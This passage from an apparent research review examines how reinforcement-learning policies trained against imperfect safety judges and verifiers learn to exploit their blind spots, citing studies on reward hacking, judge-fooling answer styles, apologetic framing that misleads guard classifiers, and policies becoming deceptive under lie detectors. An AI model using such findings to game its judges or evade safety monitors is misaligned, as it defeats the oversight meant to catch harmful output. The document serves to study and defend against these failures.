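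| Answer rewritten as a story | HarmBench classifier | Miss rate up from 12% to 36% | Missed harm |
| Answer rewritten as a story | Llama Guard 3 | False-alarm rate up from 12% to 18% | False alarm |
| Apology added to an answer | GPT-4 Turbo | 97-point bias between near-identical answers, 15-point shift between different models' answers | Wrong ranking, which can favor harmful answers |
| Request in encoded form (prompts) | Llama Guard | Miss rate up from 28% to 88% | Missed harm |
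| New attack prompts | Qwen3Guard-8B | Miss rate up from at most 16% to at least 64% | Missed harm |
| Answer altered to mislead the judge | WildGuard | Miss rate up from 2% to 100% | Missed harm |
| Useless answer that sounds harmful | All output-based monitors tested | Every monitor deceived | False alarm |

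## What happened when models were trained against a safety judge with a known blind spot

Most tests of a judge use a fixed set of answers, so they cannot show whether a policy drifts towards harm that the judge misses. Lee and colleagues first measured what the commercial judge Jev missed, then used Jev as the reward and tracked its misses throughout training. According to the main reference judge's labels, missed harm became rarer when the reward was Jev's probability, but more common when the researchers reduced that probability to a yes or no.

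### Jev's errors before training

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes Jev as a model trained to return calibrated decisions instead of text. Calibrated means, for example, that about 20% of the answers it rates 20% likely to be harmful are harmful. Lee and colleagues call a verdict confident if Jev gives it a probability of at least 93%, so Jev confidently passes an answer when it rates the chance of harm at about 7% or less. Using 100 labeled answers, they chose the lowest cutoff at which at least 95% of the confident verdicts were right.

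On 1,609 other answers from WildGuardTest, a public set with human labels, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful answers (11%) and confidently flagged none of the harmless ones. A later version of Jev confidently passed 29 harmful answers and again confidently flagged no harmless ones. Raising the cutoff to 99% would have reduced the confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful answers but left 63% of all answers uncertain.

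Other judges missed many of the same answers. With its cutoff set to leave as many answers uncertain as Jev's did, Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 29 of the 267. Fifteen of those were among the 30 that Jev missed, compared with about three expected if the two judges' errors were independent. WildGuard missed 16 of Jev's 30. Rao (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, likewise found that language models grading by rubric were mostly wrong where Jev was wrong.

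Some of the overlap may come from labeling errors. According to *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the test set, three people labeled each answer and the majority label was used, but their chance-corrected agreement on harm was only 0.50. If the majority wrongly labeled a harmless answer harmful, several good judges would all appear to miss it. The answers also came from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, so the 11% does not predict how much harm Jev would miss in answers from a policy it is training.

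### Six rewards and two measures

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps. They compared six rewards for answers to harmful prompts and ran each combination of reward and model with two random seeds.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Llama runs | Qwen runs |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability that the answer is harmless | 5 | 2 |
| The same, with a helpfulness score added on other prompts | 2 | 2 |
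| 1 if Jev rates harm below 50%, otherwise 0 | 2 | none |
| Jev's probability, with GPT-4o-mini deciding uncertain cases | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini's yes/no verdict on every answer | 2 | 2 |
| WildGuard's probability instead of Jev's | 2 | none |

The first row includes three extra runs with a different drift penalty or learning rate. Eleven of the 23 runs used Jev's probability as the whole reward on harmful prompts. On other prompts, every reward penalized refusals.

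Two reference judges, Qwen3Guard-8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, labeled the answers to harmful prompts without affecting the reward. Lee and colleagues then calculated two figures for each run. The share is the percentage of harmful answers that the training judge confidently passed, and the amount is the number of those answers as a percentage of all answers to harmful prompts. The two are linked:

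$$\text{amount} = \text{share} \times \text{rate of harmful answers}$$

If the share rises while the amount falls, training is removing the harm that the judge catches faster than the harm it misses. Lee and colleagues call this concentration. If the amount rises significantly, the policy is giving more of the harmful answers that the judge misses, which they call escape.

The analysis compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299. It tested significance by repeatedly resampling whole prompts, since eight answers to one prompt are not independent. Training was already under way during the first 50 steps, so the comparison may leave out some of the early improvement. With the same seed, Llama's rate of harmful answers over those steps was 10.3% with Jev's probability as the reward and 17.1% with the yes/no reward, although both runs started from the same model.

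The table gives the main results. The first three figures use Qwen3Guard's labels, with Controversial answers counted as safe.

| Run | Rate of harmful answers | Share missed | Amount missed | Amount missed by gpt-oss's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, probability, seed 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% |
| Llama, probability, seed 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 1.12% → 0.72% |
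| Qwen, probability, seed 1 | 13.6% → 4.5% | 11.9% → 26.4% | 1.62% → 1.19% | 0.97% → 0.56% |
| Qwen, probability, seed 2 | 13.0% → 3.7% | 8.7% → 12.2% | 1.14% → 0.45% | 1.43% → 0.45% |
| Llama, yes/no, seed 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 1.42% → 1.98% |
| Llama, yes/no, seed 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.49% → 2.16% |
| Llama, WildGuard, seed 1 | 8.8% → 0.4% | 3.1% → 55.2% | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% |
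| Llama, WildGuard, seed 2 | 10.1% → 0.6% | 1.5% → 33.0% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.18% → 1.54% |

### Missed harm fell when the reward was a probability

The amount of missed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, according to Qwen3Guard's labels, and the fall was significant in seven. It fell in ten of the 11 according to gpt-oss's labels. The share of missed harm rose in nine runs according to Qwen3Guard's labels.

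The reduction in harm that Jev missed varied a lot between seeds. In the first Llama run, missed harm fell by 64%, nearly as much as harm that Jev caught or was unsure about, which fell by 72%. In the second run, missed harm fell by only 25%, while the other harm fell by 78%.

A policy can also reduce missed harm by refusing more prompts of every kind. This did not happen on Llama, where the refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard's harmless prompts that sound harmful fell from 28.7% to 25.6% in one run and 15.7% in the other. On Qwen the rate rose from 17.9% to 47.8% and 76.9%, so some of Qwen's improvement may have come from refusing more prompts in general.

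Llama's answers to ordinary instructions also got shorter, from an average of 444 tokens to 183 and 283. If its answers to harmful prompts shortened in the same way, some may have become less harmful just because they contained less detail.

### Missed harm rose when the reward was yes or no

The yes/no runs used the same judge, the same question and the same kind of prompts. Yet missed harm rose significantly in both, by 1.5 and 1.7 points, according to Qwen3Guard's labels, and gpt-oss's labels also showed an increase. In the second run, missed harm almost doubled even though the total rate of harmful answers fell by about a third.

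This would not have shown up on an ordinary benchmark such as HarmBench, where the attack success rate fell from 28.7% to 16.3% and 16.7%. One of the runs with Jev's probability as the reward ended at a similar 15.3%.

Most of the evidence for the increase comes from a small group of prompts. Medical and mental-health requests made up about 10% of the harmful prompts, and missed harm on them rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points. On the remaining prompts it rose by 1.1 and 1.2 points, and neither rise was significant. Lee and colleagues made this split after seeing the results, and there was no significant change on the health prompts under gpt-oss's labels. Whether health advice is harmful is often a matter of judgment, so part of the measured escape may reflect Qwen3Guard's standard.

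Rewards based on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts produced a weaker version of the same pattern. On Llama, missed harm rose in all four runs but never significantly, and on Qwen it fell in all four. Lee and colleagues did not try Jev's yes/no reward on Qwen, so the clearest case of escape comes from two runs of one model.

### Why the form of the reward could matter

When Llama was trained on Jev's yes/no verdicts, all responses got the same reward in 92% of the harmful-prompt groups, so those groups gave no training signal. The share was 70% to 75% when the reward was Jev's probability instead. On Qwen, it was 40% with Jev's probability and 85% to 86% with GPT-4o-mini's yes/no verdicts.

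The policy could learn about missed harm from the additional groups that give a signal under the probability reward. That reward can penalize a harmful answer that Jev passes, if the answer scores slightly below the refusals.

Using the probability as the reward helps much less if the group also contains a harmful answer that Jev catches. Suppose that, in a group of eight, Jev rates six refusals 0.1% likely to be harmful, one harmful answer 5% and another 90%. The advantages are then about +0.40 for each refusal, +0.24 for the missed harmful answer and −2.64 for the caught one. Training therefore favors the missed answer, though less strongly than the refusals. With the yes/no reward, the missed answer and the refusals would all get +0.38.

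This explanation holds only if Jev usually gives the harmful answers it misses a slightly higher harm score than refusals to the same prompt. Comparing those scores within each saved group would test this directly.

Lee and colleagues also describe the yes/no signal as oversized. In groups with any signal early in training, the standard deviation of the rewards was about 0.41 with yes/no rewards and 0.06 with probability rewards. But as Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents, their training library divides by that standard deviation, so the difference in size largely disappears before the update. The difference in which groups provide any signal seems a better explanation.

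Dividing by the standard deviation has drawbacks for both kinds of reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training agents, proves that if rewards contain random error, updates become noisier as the real differences between rewards shrink. For pass/fail rewards, the formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) implies that an improvement on a prompt gets about five times as much weight at a pass rate of 99% as at 50%. So once caught harm is rare, the few groups that contain it get more weight, and those are the groups in which training also favors missed harm.

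A reward with a few grades might keep enough of the information. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) examines what pass/fail verdicts conceal when a judge grades mathematics and science answers on seven criteria. If every score on a criterion moves proportionally closer to the pass mark or further from it, no verdict changes. Cole proved that adding a middle grade makes such a change detectable if the scores follow a normal distribution. Using three grades also made the change detectable in all 14 constructed examples.

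Even continuous scores could not distinguish real improvement from some other changes, such as a more flattering style that raises the scores on every criterion in the expected proportions. Cole tested whether observers could detect changes, not whether three grades produce a safer policy. Lee and colleagues did not try intermediate grades.

### With WildGuard as the judge, the reference judges disagreed

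The share of harmful answers that WildGuard missed changed most when its probability was used as the reward. In one run, by Qwen3Guard's labels, that share rose from 3.1% to 55.2%. But the missed answers were about as common as before, because the total rate of harmful answers had fallen from 8.8% to 0.4%.

By gpt-oss's labels, the amount rose significantly in that run, from 0.95% to 2.01%. It rose in the other run too, but not significantly. Most of the answers behind the significant rise began with a refusal and then gave the requested content. Of 310 such answers, Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 unsafe, so a study with Qwen3Guard as its only reference would have reported no change. Both runs also ended with higher scores than the starting model on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful answers, which supports gpt-oss's labels.

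Because judges are sensitive to apologetic wording, a policy could learn to write answers like these. *WildGuard* reports a related problem in an early version of its classifier, which often misclassified answers that complied but included caveats or warnings. The team generated extra training examples of that kind to improve its detection of refusals, but these may not have been enough to make its harm scores reliable as a reward. However, nobody checked the answers from these runs by hand, so some of gpt-oss's labels could be false alarms.

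### Few of the measured misses were harmful by human labels

Two people labeled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability and a stronger drift penalty. The sample included 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labeled Unsafe or Controversial. In the final human labels, only eight of the 60 were harmful (13.3%, 95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%). Only the 18 answers that Qwen3Guard had labeled Unsafe count in the two measures, and two of those were harmful. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference judge overstated the level of missed harm seven- to ninefold.

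The human labels are also uncertain. The annotators agreed on about 85% of the answers they both labeled, but most answers were plainly harmless, so much of that agreement could be expected by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.21. One designated annotator's verdict settled the 29 disagreements. If an answer instead counts as harmful when either annotator labeled it harmful, the 13.3% figure rises to 33.3%.

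The reference judge also missed some harm. People labeled ten of the confidently passed answers harmful: the eight above and two that Qwen3Guard had called safe. Qwen3Guard had labeled only two of the ten Unsafe, so the measure of missed harm would have left out the other eight. Roughly, of 1,000 answers to harmful prompts late in these runs, about ten would count as missed harm under this measure. People would finally label about one of those ten harmful, along with about one more among the many answers that both judges call safe. Each of these last two estimates rests on only two labeled answers.

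Stronger judges did little better. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged one of the ten answers, the same one that gpt-oss had flagged. Even leading models may share Jev's blind spot. But the two annotators did not agree that any of the ten was harmful, so the judges may instead have been taking one side of a reasonable disagreement, and ten answers are too few to tell which explanation is right.

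The sample came only from the end of training, so it cannot show whether missed harm, as labeled by humans, rose or fell. In the main run, the measured amount fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. If 5% of the measured misses were really harmful at the start and 14% at the end, the real amount would have stayed about the same. Nothing suggests that this share changed so much, but the audit cannot rule it out. The yes/no runs had no human audit, so the evidence for escape has the same weakness.

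### The three claims about the judge's limit

When the reward was Jev's probability, the policies gave fewer of the harmful answers that Jev confidently passed, by both reference judges' labels. This does not fit the claim that a policy cannot improve at all in its judge's blind spot. No run repeated a prompt, so the later prompts were new to the policy. On Llama, over-refusal did not rise in the two main runs.

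However, this blind spot covers answers that Jev rated less than about 7% likely to be harmful, and within that range Jev may still have rated harmful answers slightly more likely to be harmful than refusals. The policy may have learned from those small differences, or it may have learned to avoid the harm that Jev caught and generalized from it. It is unclear from these runs which happened, so it is also unclear whether a policy would improve on harm that its judge scores exactly like a refusal.

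The weaker claim, that the judge does not directly push the model towards refusal in its blind spot, holds by design for the yes/no reward, which treated every answer rated below 50% as perfectly safe. The measure of missed harm does not count answers rated between 7% and 50%, so more harm may have earned full reward than the table shows. Under the probability reward, whether the claim holds depends on how Jev ranked the answers within each group.

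Judging by the reference labels, training did not make the blind spot worse in most of the probability-reward runs. The two yes/no runs support the claim that it does, and their results match the calculation in which harm the judge misses becomes more probable as harm it catches becomes less probable. It therefore seems possible, but not guaranteed, that a model trained against an imperfect judge will avoid this effect.

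The study is too small to show how often it happens. Both policies had seven or eight billion parameters, and the researchers trained small sets of added weights instead of the whole models. Results varied between checkpoints as well as seeds. In one Llama run with GPT-4o-mini's yes/no verdicts, HarmBench attack success fell from 73.0% at step 100 to 1.7% at step 200. Lee and colleagues set only the confidence cutoff in advance and derived the rule for identifying escape from the study itself. They knew how often Jev missed harm in the test set, but did not sort its 30 misses by type and track each type through training.

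### Other runs that compare a judge's errors with the policy's

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* offers a partial comparison, because two outside judges scored the policy before and after safety training. In the run that rewarded both safety and helpfulness, with visible reasoning off, the unsafe rate fell from 52.5% to 13.5% according to Qwen3-235B, a large general model, and from 35.3% to 1.9% according to WildGuard.

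These totals bound the share of answers that Qwen3-235B flagged but WildGuard passed. That share was at least 17.2% before training and at most 13.5% afterwards, so it fell. After training, these answers made up at least 86% of everything Qwen3-235B flagged. This resembles concentration, although WildGuard was not the training judge and Qwen3-235B may have raised false alarms. With reasoning on, the bounds overlap, so they don't show whether the share fell.

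The Qwen team's run, which used the guard classifier's verdict as the only reward, also shows that training on a yes/no verdict does not always lead a model to exploit the judge's blind spot. After training, the outside judges rated almost none of the model's answers unsafe (0.3% and 0%), because it refused nearly every request, including those in a judge's blind spot. Lee and colleagues discouraged such blanket refusal in their runs by penalizing refusals of harmless prompts.

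A policy has a stronger incentive to exploit a judge when the judge's errors earn it more reward than good behavior does. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models with rewards that favored an undetected lie over the truth. GRPO produced either honest or highly deceptive policies, depending partly on how many lies the detector caught.

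Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, compared a judge's errors with the policy's behavior across 814 runs. They did not test harm, but trained policies to either answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When the judge accepted wrong answers in no particular pattern, the policy learned those answers to the training questions, but on new questions the judge accepted its wrong answers no more often than chance would predict.

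A judge's errors did spread to new questions when they affected a whole kind of question. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the policy then refused 98% of the new questions of that kind that it could previously answer. In safety training, the closest equivalent is a judge that wrongly flags answers about one harmless topic and so teaches the policy to refuse the whole topic. Wrongly accepting harmful answers could have a different effect, because accepting an answer does not teach the policy a new refusal.

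## Which judge errors a model learns to exploit

In the safety runs, training sometimes led the policy to produce many more outputs that the judge misjudged, and sometimes such outputs stayed rare. Most controlled evidence on when each happens comes from mathematics, with some from programming. Researchers know the true answers in these fields, so they can count a judge's errors throughout training without a reference judge. Accepting a wrong answer in these studies corresponds to missing harm, and rejecting a correct one corresponds to a false alarm.

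### Random errors mostly slow training

A judge's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. It is systematic if its probability also depends on something else about the prompt or the answer, such as the answer's format. A policy can learn to write in a format that the judge wrongly accepts, but it cannot learn to exploit random errors, because every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted.

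*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes random errors with Youden's index:

$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

With yes/no rewards, $J$ is also the average reward for a right answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. The theory predicts that if $J$ is positive, errors slow the training but do not change its end point. If $J$ is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative, it gets worse. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that experiments on programming agreed with the theory, although wrong acceptances did more damage than wrong rejections at the same $J$. They add that a drift penalty makes the end point depend on $J$ too. Safety training usually has such a penalty, so random misses could leave some harm in place no matter how long the training runs.

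Yang and colleagues tested seven guard classifiers on disguised Chinese requests. The rates they measured give a $J$ between 0.20 and 0.51 for six of the classifiers and −0.25 for PolyGuard, which accepted a larger share of the unsafe answers than of the safe ones. If these errors were random, training with any of the six would slowly make a policy safer, and training with PolyGuard would make it more harmful.

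The most optimistic results come from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), which trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs with unit tests as the judge. It inverted every test result in a randomly chosen share of the groups. With 20% of groups inverted, the policy scored within 1 point of the 89.0% it reached with correct rewards. The 95% interval for that difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than 1 point. With 30% inverted, the score stayed within about 2 points of 89.0%, and at 40% and above it dropped substantially.

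GRPO's group comparison explains much of this tolerance. Inverting all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens to a share $p$ of groups, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one, so it keeps the correct sign as long as $p$ is below one half. Errors in individual answers are worse because they change the ranking within a group. At an error rate of 10%, inverting whole groups gave a best score of 89.1%, inverting single answers gave 86.4%, and inverting single test results gave 85.4%.

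Policies differ in how much error they tolerate. In a mathematics study that Gupta and Joshi describe, inverting the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final test score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the literature may overstate how much error policies tolerate.

Plesner and colleagues sampled new errors each time the policy received a prompt, and they point out that this does not model a judge's persistent blind spots. Their results therefore support training with a judge that misses harm at random, but provide little evidence about one that always misses the same kind.

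### Systematic errors can do far more damage

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, with a program that checked the answers exactly, and then added errors to the program. The table shows the share of new problems each trained model solved in one attempt.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
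|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two words had such different effects because each came with a different kind of answer. Answers that began with "Certainly" still contained mostly correct working, so the policy learned to add reasonably well before right and wrong answers began to receive the same reward. Answers containing "python" imitated a computer program and then made up its output, so rewarding them taught the policy to stop calculating.

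Egashira and colleagues measured how good the answers containing a pattern are by their conditional advantage, the average advantage an error-free judge would give them. They ran the experiment with 51 short phrases. Phrases that went with better answers tended to spread, even if they were uncommon at first, and kept the policy from performing as well as it could have. Phrases that went with worse answers ruined the policy if they were common and faded if they were rare. Two of these had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. Training with the one that appeared in 12.8% of the starting policy's answers ended at 2% accuracy, while training with the one that appeared in 5.9% ended at 89%.

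The error rate at the start of training would not have predicted these outcomes. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one only if they fell on one side of it. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet the policy ended up worse than when the checker accepted them on both sides, probably because the reward now pushed its answers toward that one side.

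Some systematic errors stay harmless because the policy cannot exploit them. Gupta and Joshi cite a programming study in which weak unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed performance on new tests. This extra reward did not grow over 800 steps.

### Accuracy levels at which judges helped or hurt

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, using language models of different accuracy as judges. As Gupta and Joshi summarize the results, the judges that scored 61% and 81% on a test set of right and wrong answers left the policy worse than it started, while those that scored 92% and 95% improved it. No language-model judge scored between 81% and 92%, so the results don't show how accurate a judge must be to improve the policy.

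These levels do not transfer directly to safety. The mathematics judges saw the correct answer alongside the policy's answer, whereas a safety judge never has such a reference. Without the correct answer, the judge that had scored 92% scored 74%. Half the answers in the mathematics test set were also wrong, so accuracies on it are not comparable with the 80% to 84% that most of the guard classifiers reached on a set that was 20% unsafe. On a balanced set with the same error rates, the best of those classifiers would score 76% and WildGuard 60%.

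Plesner and colleagues also replaced their unit tests with language models, in one run each. The policy's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge, compared with 90.0% with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's real score peaked at 70.4%, then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct programs their policies wrote. The smaller judge's rewards went to incorrect programs more often, an error that corresponds to missing harm, but the judges also differed in other ways.

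### Exposure predicts which error the policy exploits first

For a policy to exploit an error, it must produce the wrongly accepted answer in the first place. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, $p$ is the share of them that follow a given pattern, and $f$ is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is the expected number of times per step that training rewards the pattern.

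They studied 14 patterns of empty answer to mathematics problems, such as claiming that the answer is correct without solving anything. Without fine-tuning, their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced any of these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers. They therefore fine-tuned it to produce each pattern at a chosen rate before starting reinforcement learning.

In one run, the policy wrote 256 answers per step. It falsely claimed authority in 2.13% of its answers, and the judge accepted 61% of these, so the exposure was $256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3$. It claimed to have a proof in only 0.59% of its answers, so the exposure was about 1.4 even though the judge accepted 90% of these. The policy began to exploit the claim of authority at step 60. A developer who had looked only at the judge's error rates would have expected it to exploit the claim to have a proof instead.

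Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the highest error rate in only six and was the most frequent in only two. For six further runs, Lyu and colleagues chose pairs of patterns that exposure ranked differently from either error rate or frequency. They recorded their predictions in advance, and all of them were correct.

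Exposure also roughly predicted whether and when exploitation would start. On hard problems, the policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 13 main runs where some pattern had an exposure of at least 1.92, and in none of the eight seeded runs where every pattern was below that. Doubling the exposure about halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's own answers, and the model it was built from was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one run, because the more accurate judge accepted some of the empty answers far more often.

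The experiment required fine-tuning the policy to produce the patterns, but this makes the setting artificial. In the main runs, empty answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. All the runs used one small policy, and the detectors could find only the 14 patterns they were written for.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues sorted the problems by how often the original policy solved them, into a hard set (about 17% of the time) and an easy set (about 76%). They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in which set they used. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge only in the run on the hard problems, and in the other five it did so in neither run.

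The group advantage explains the direction of this result. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7}{8}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

The factor of 7/8 appears because the training software divides by the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the standard deviation used in this report's earlier examples. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted answer therefore received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem and 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one.

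A pattern must also do better than the policy's other answers to the same prompt. The judge accepted the claim of authority 61% of the time. If the judge accepts 21% of all answers, as on the hard problems, the claim's average advantage is about +0.9, counting the times the judge rejects it. If the judge accepts 64%, as on the easy problems, the average is slightly negative because an honest attempt is more likely to succeed.

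The same reasoning may explain another result from Egashira and colleagues. When their checker accepted answers containing "python" only half the time, the policy stopped exploiting the error and learned to add almost as well as with a correct checker. Once the policy gets most sums right by adding, an answer that relies on "python" receives a below-average reward because it is accepted only half the time.

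It also explains why exposure predicts only the first pattern. Once one pattern makes up most of each group, the average acceptance rate approaches that pattern's rate, so only responses the judge accepts more often can become more common. In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second pattern became more common later, and in all six the judge accepted it more often than the first. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap between them.

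### Better judges were fooled less deeply

Policies can also exploit a judge with ordinary wrong answers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The judges read the problem and the solution without a reference answer, and the reward was the judge's estimated probability that the answer was correct. The table shows the seven judges paired with the smaller policy, at the start of training and after 150 steps. Depth is how far the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from its starting level towards 100%, averaged over the last 50 of those steps.

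| Judge | AUROC at start | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 67% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 85% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 83% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 99% |
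| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 98% |

Acceptance rose for every judge in the table, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell. Across all 12 pairings of judge and policy, the correlation between AUROC and depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, depth was lower for the larger judge. Size mattered less across families, since the three judges with seven or eight billion parameters ranged from 37% to 85%.

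The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake. In one example, every step was correct except the final sum. The policies needed no special preparation to produce such answers, because they already made many mistakes. The smaller policy wrote 64 answers per step, about 78% of them wrong at first, and the weakest Qwen judge accepted about 45% of the wrong ones. That gives an exposure of about 22 per step, several times higher than in the example from Lyu and colleagues. Using a probability as the reward was associated with less missed harm in the safety runs, but it did not prevent exploitation here.

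Wang tested whether the judge's quality or the gap in ability between judge and policy determines how fast and how deeply the policy exploits the judge. Two comparisons planned in advance were evidence against the gap explanation. In one, the judge in the pairing with the larger gap was fooled 3.5 times sooner. But Wang calculated the gap partly from the judge's AUROC, so the two explanations overlap, and 12 pairings were too few to separate them. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it came from a different model family, so the study provides little evidence about policies that are more capable than their judges.

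A control run rewarded the true answer instead of the judge's opinion. This raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges probably caused its lack of progress in the other runs. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat results are weak evidence that the judges held it back. Its steep falls under the weaker judges are better evidence of the judges' effect, because its accuracy stayed near 32% when the reward was correct.

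These results differ from the best-known account of the problem, the overoptimization curves for learned reward models that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published in 2022. In those curves, training first improves the true quality of the answers and later reduces it, while the score keeps rising. The problem was less severe with larger reward models, which agrees with Wang's comparison within families. In Wang's runs, the early improvement was missing or too small to detect. No pairing gained more than 4 points on held-out problems at any stage.

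### What carries over to refusals

None of these studies trained a policy to refuse, so their application to safety is an inference. A well-trained policy rarely gives harmful answers, so it should seldom discover which ones its judge would let through. Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment on an instruction-trained model that never wrote "python" in its answers. It therefore never triggered the checker's error, and it learned about as well as with a correct checker. Likewise, the policies that Lyu and colleagues had not prepared never exploited the judge within 300 steps.

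A new attack changes this. Suppose that at each step the policy writes 256 answers to harmful requests, and the judge passes every refusal and 80% of the harmful answers written in a certain style. These figures and the ones below are invented.

| | Familiar requests | Requests using a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 95% | 2% |
| Harmful answers in the missed style | 0.1% | 10% |
| Refusals rewarded per step | 243 | 5 |
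| Missed harmful answers rewarded per step | 0.2 | 20 |

The judge is equally wrong in both columns, but the exposure is a hundred times higher in the second. Each reward also brings a larger advantage there, because the judge catches most of the other answers. A successful attack is like a hard mathematics problem in that the policy rarely finds the right answer, so any answer the judge accepts earns a large advantage. A refusal would earn the same advantage as a harmful answer the judge misses, but the policy produces four times as many missed harmful answers as refusals.

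Adding attacks to the training prompts can therefore backfire if the judge does not recognize the harmful answers they produce, because the model then gives more of the answers that the judge gets wrong. Supervised training on written refusals would reduce that risk by making refusals common before reinforcement learning begins.

By the main reference judge's labels, the safety runs on Llama started with roughly 1.5 to 2.5 answers per step containing missed harm. Exploitation began at a similar level in Lyu and colleagues' runs, but the comparison is loose because their figure is for a single pattern in a different task.

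Refusing is also much easier than solving a hard problem, which should make exploitation less likely in safety training. When Egashira and colleagues made their checker reject every answer in English, Qwen learned to do math in Chinese, because only correct answers in another language earned a reward. Similarly, a policy that earns nothing for plainly harmful answers could learn to put the same content in a form that the judge accepts. But it could also refuse, which most policies can already do for most requests.

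The results on conditional advantage suggest that training can spread the apologies and warnings that mislead judges, even if they are rare at first, because they also appear in good answers. The policy may later attach them to harmful content. A rare kind of harm that the judge misses should instead fade as the policy learns to refuse, because a harmful answer is worse than a refusal.

A policy that rarely encounters a judge's blind spot during training is not taught to exploit it, but it is not taught to refuse there either, so a later attack may still elicit the harmful response.

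Developers can estimate a model's exposure to judge errors before a run by sampling answers to the planned training prompts and counting the harmful ones that the judge passes. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 samples for each starting policy and set of problems, equal to about 5% of the number of answers in one of their training runs. A program could recognize the patterns they were counting, but people would have to label many of the harmful answers. The estimate also goes out of date as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study, which involved no training, in which a judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones.

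## Reward models with planted flaws

Researchers can plant a flaw in a reward model by corrupting part of its training data, so they know exactly where it should go wrong. They then train a policy with that reward model and measure how much of the flaw the policy learns. A natural blind spot is harder to study because counting the harmful answers that a judge approves takes a lot of human labeling, and even then, the blind spot's limits remain uncertain.

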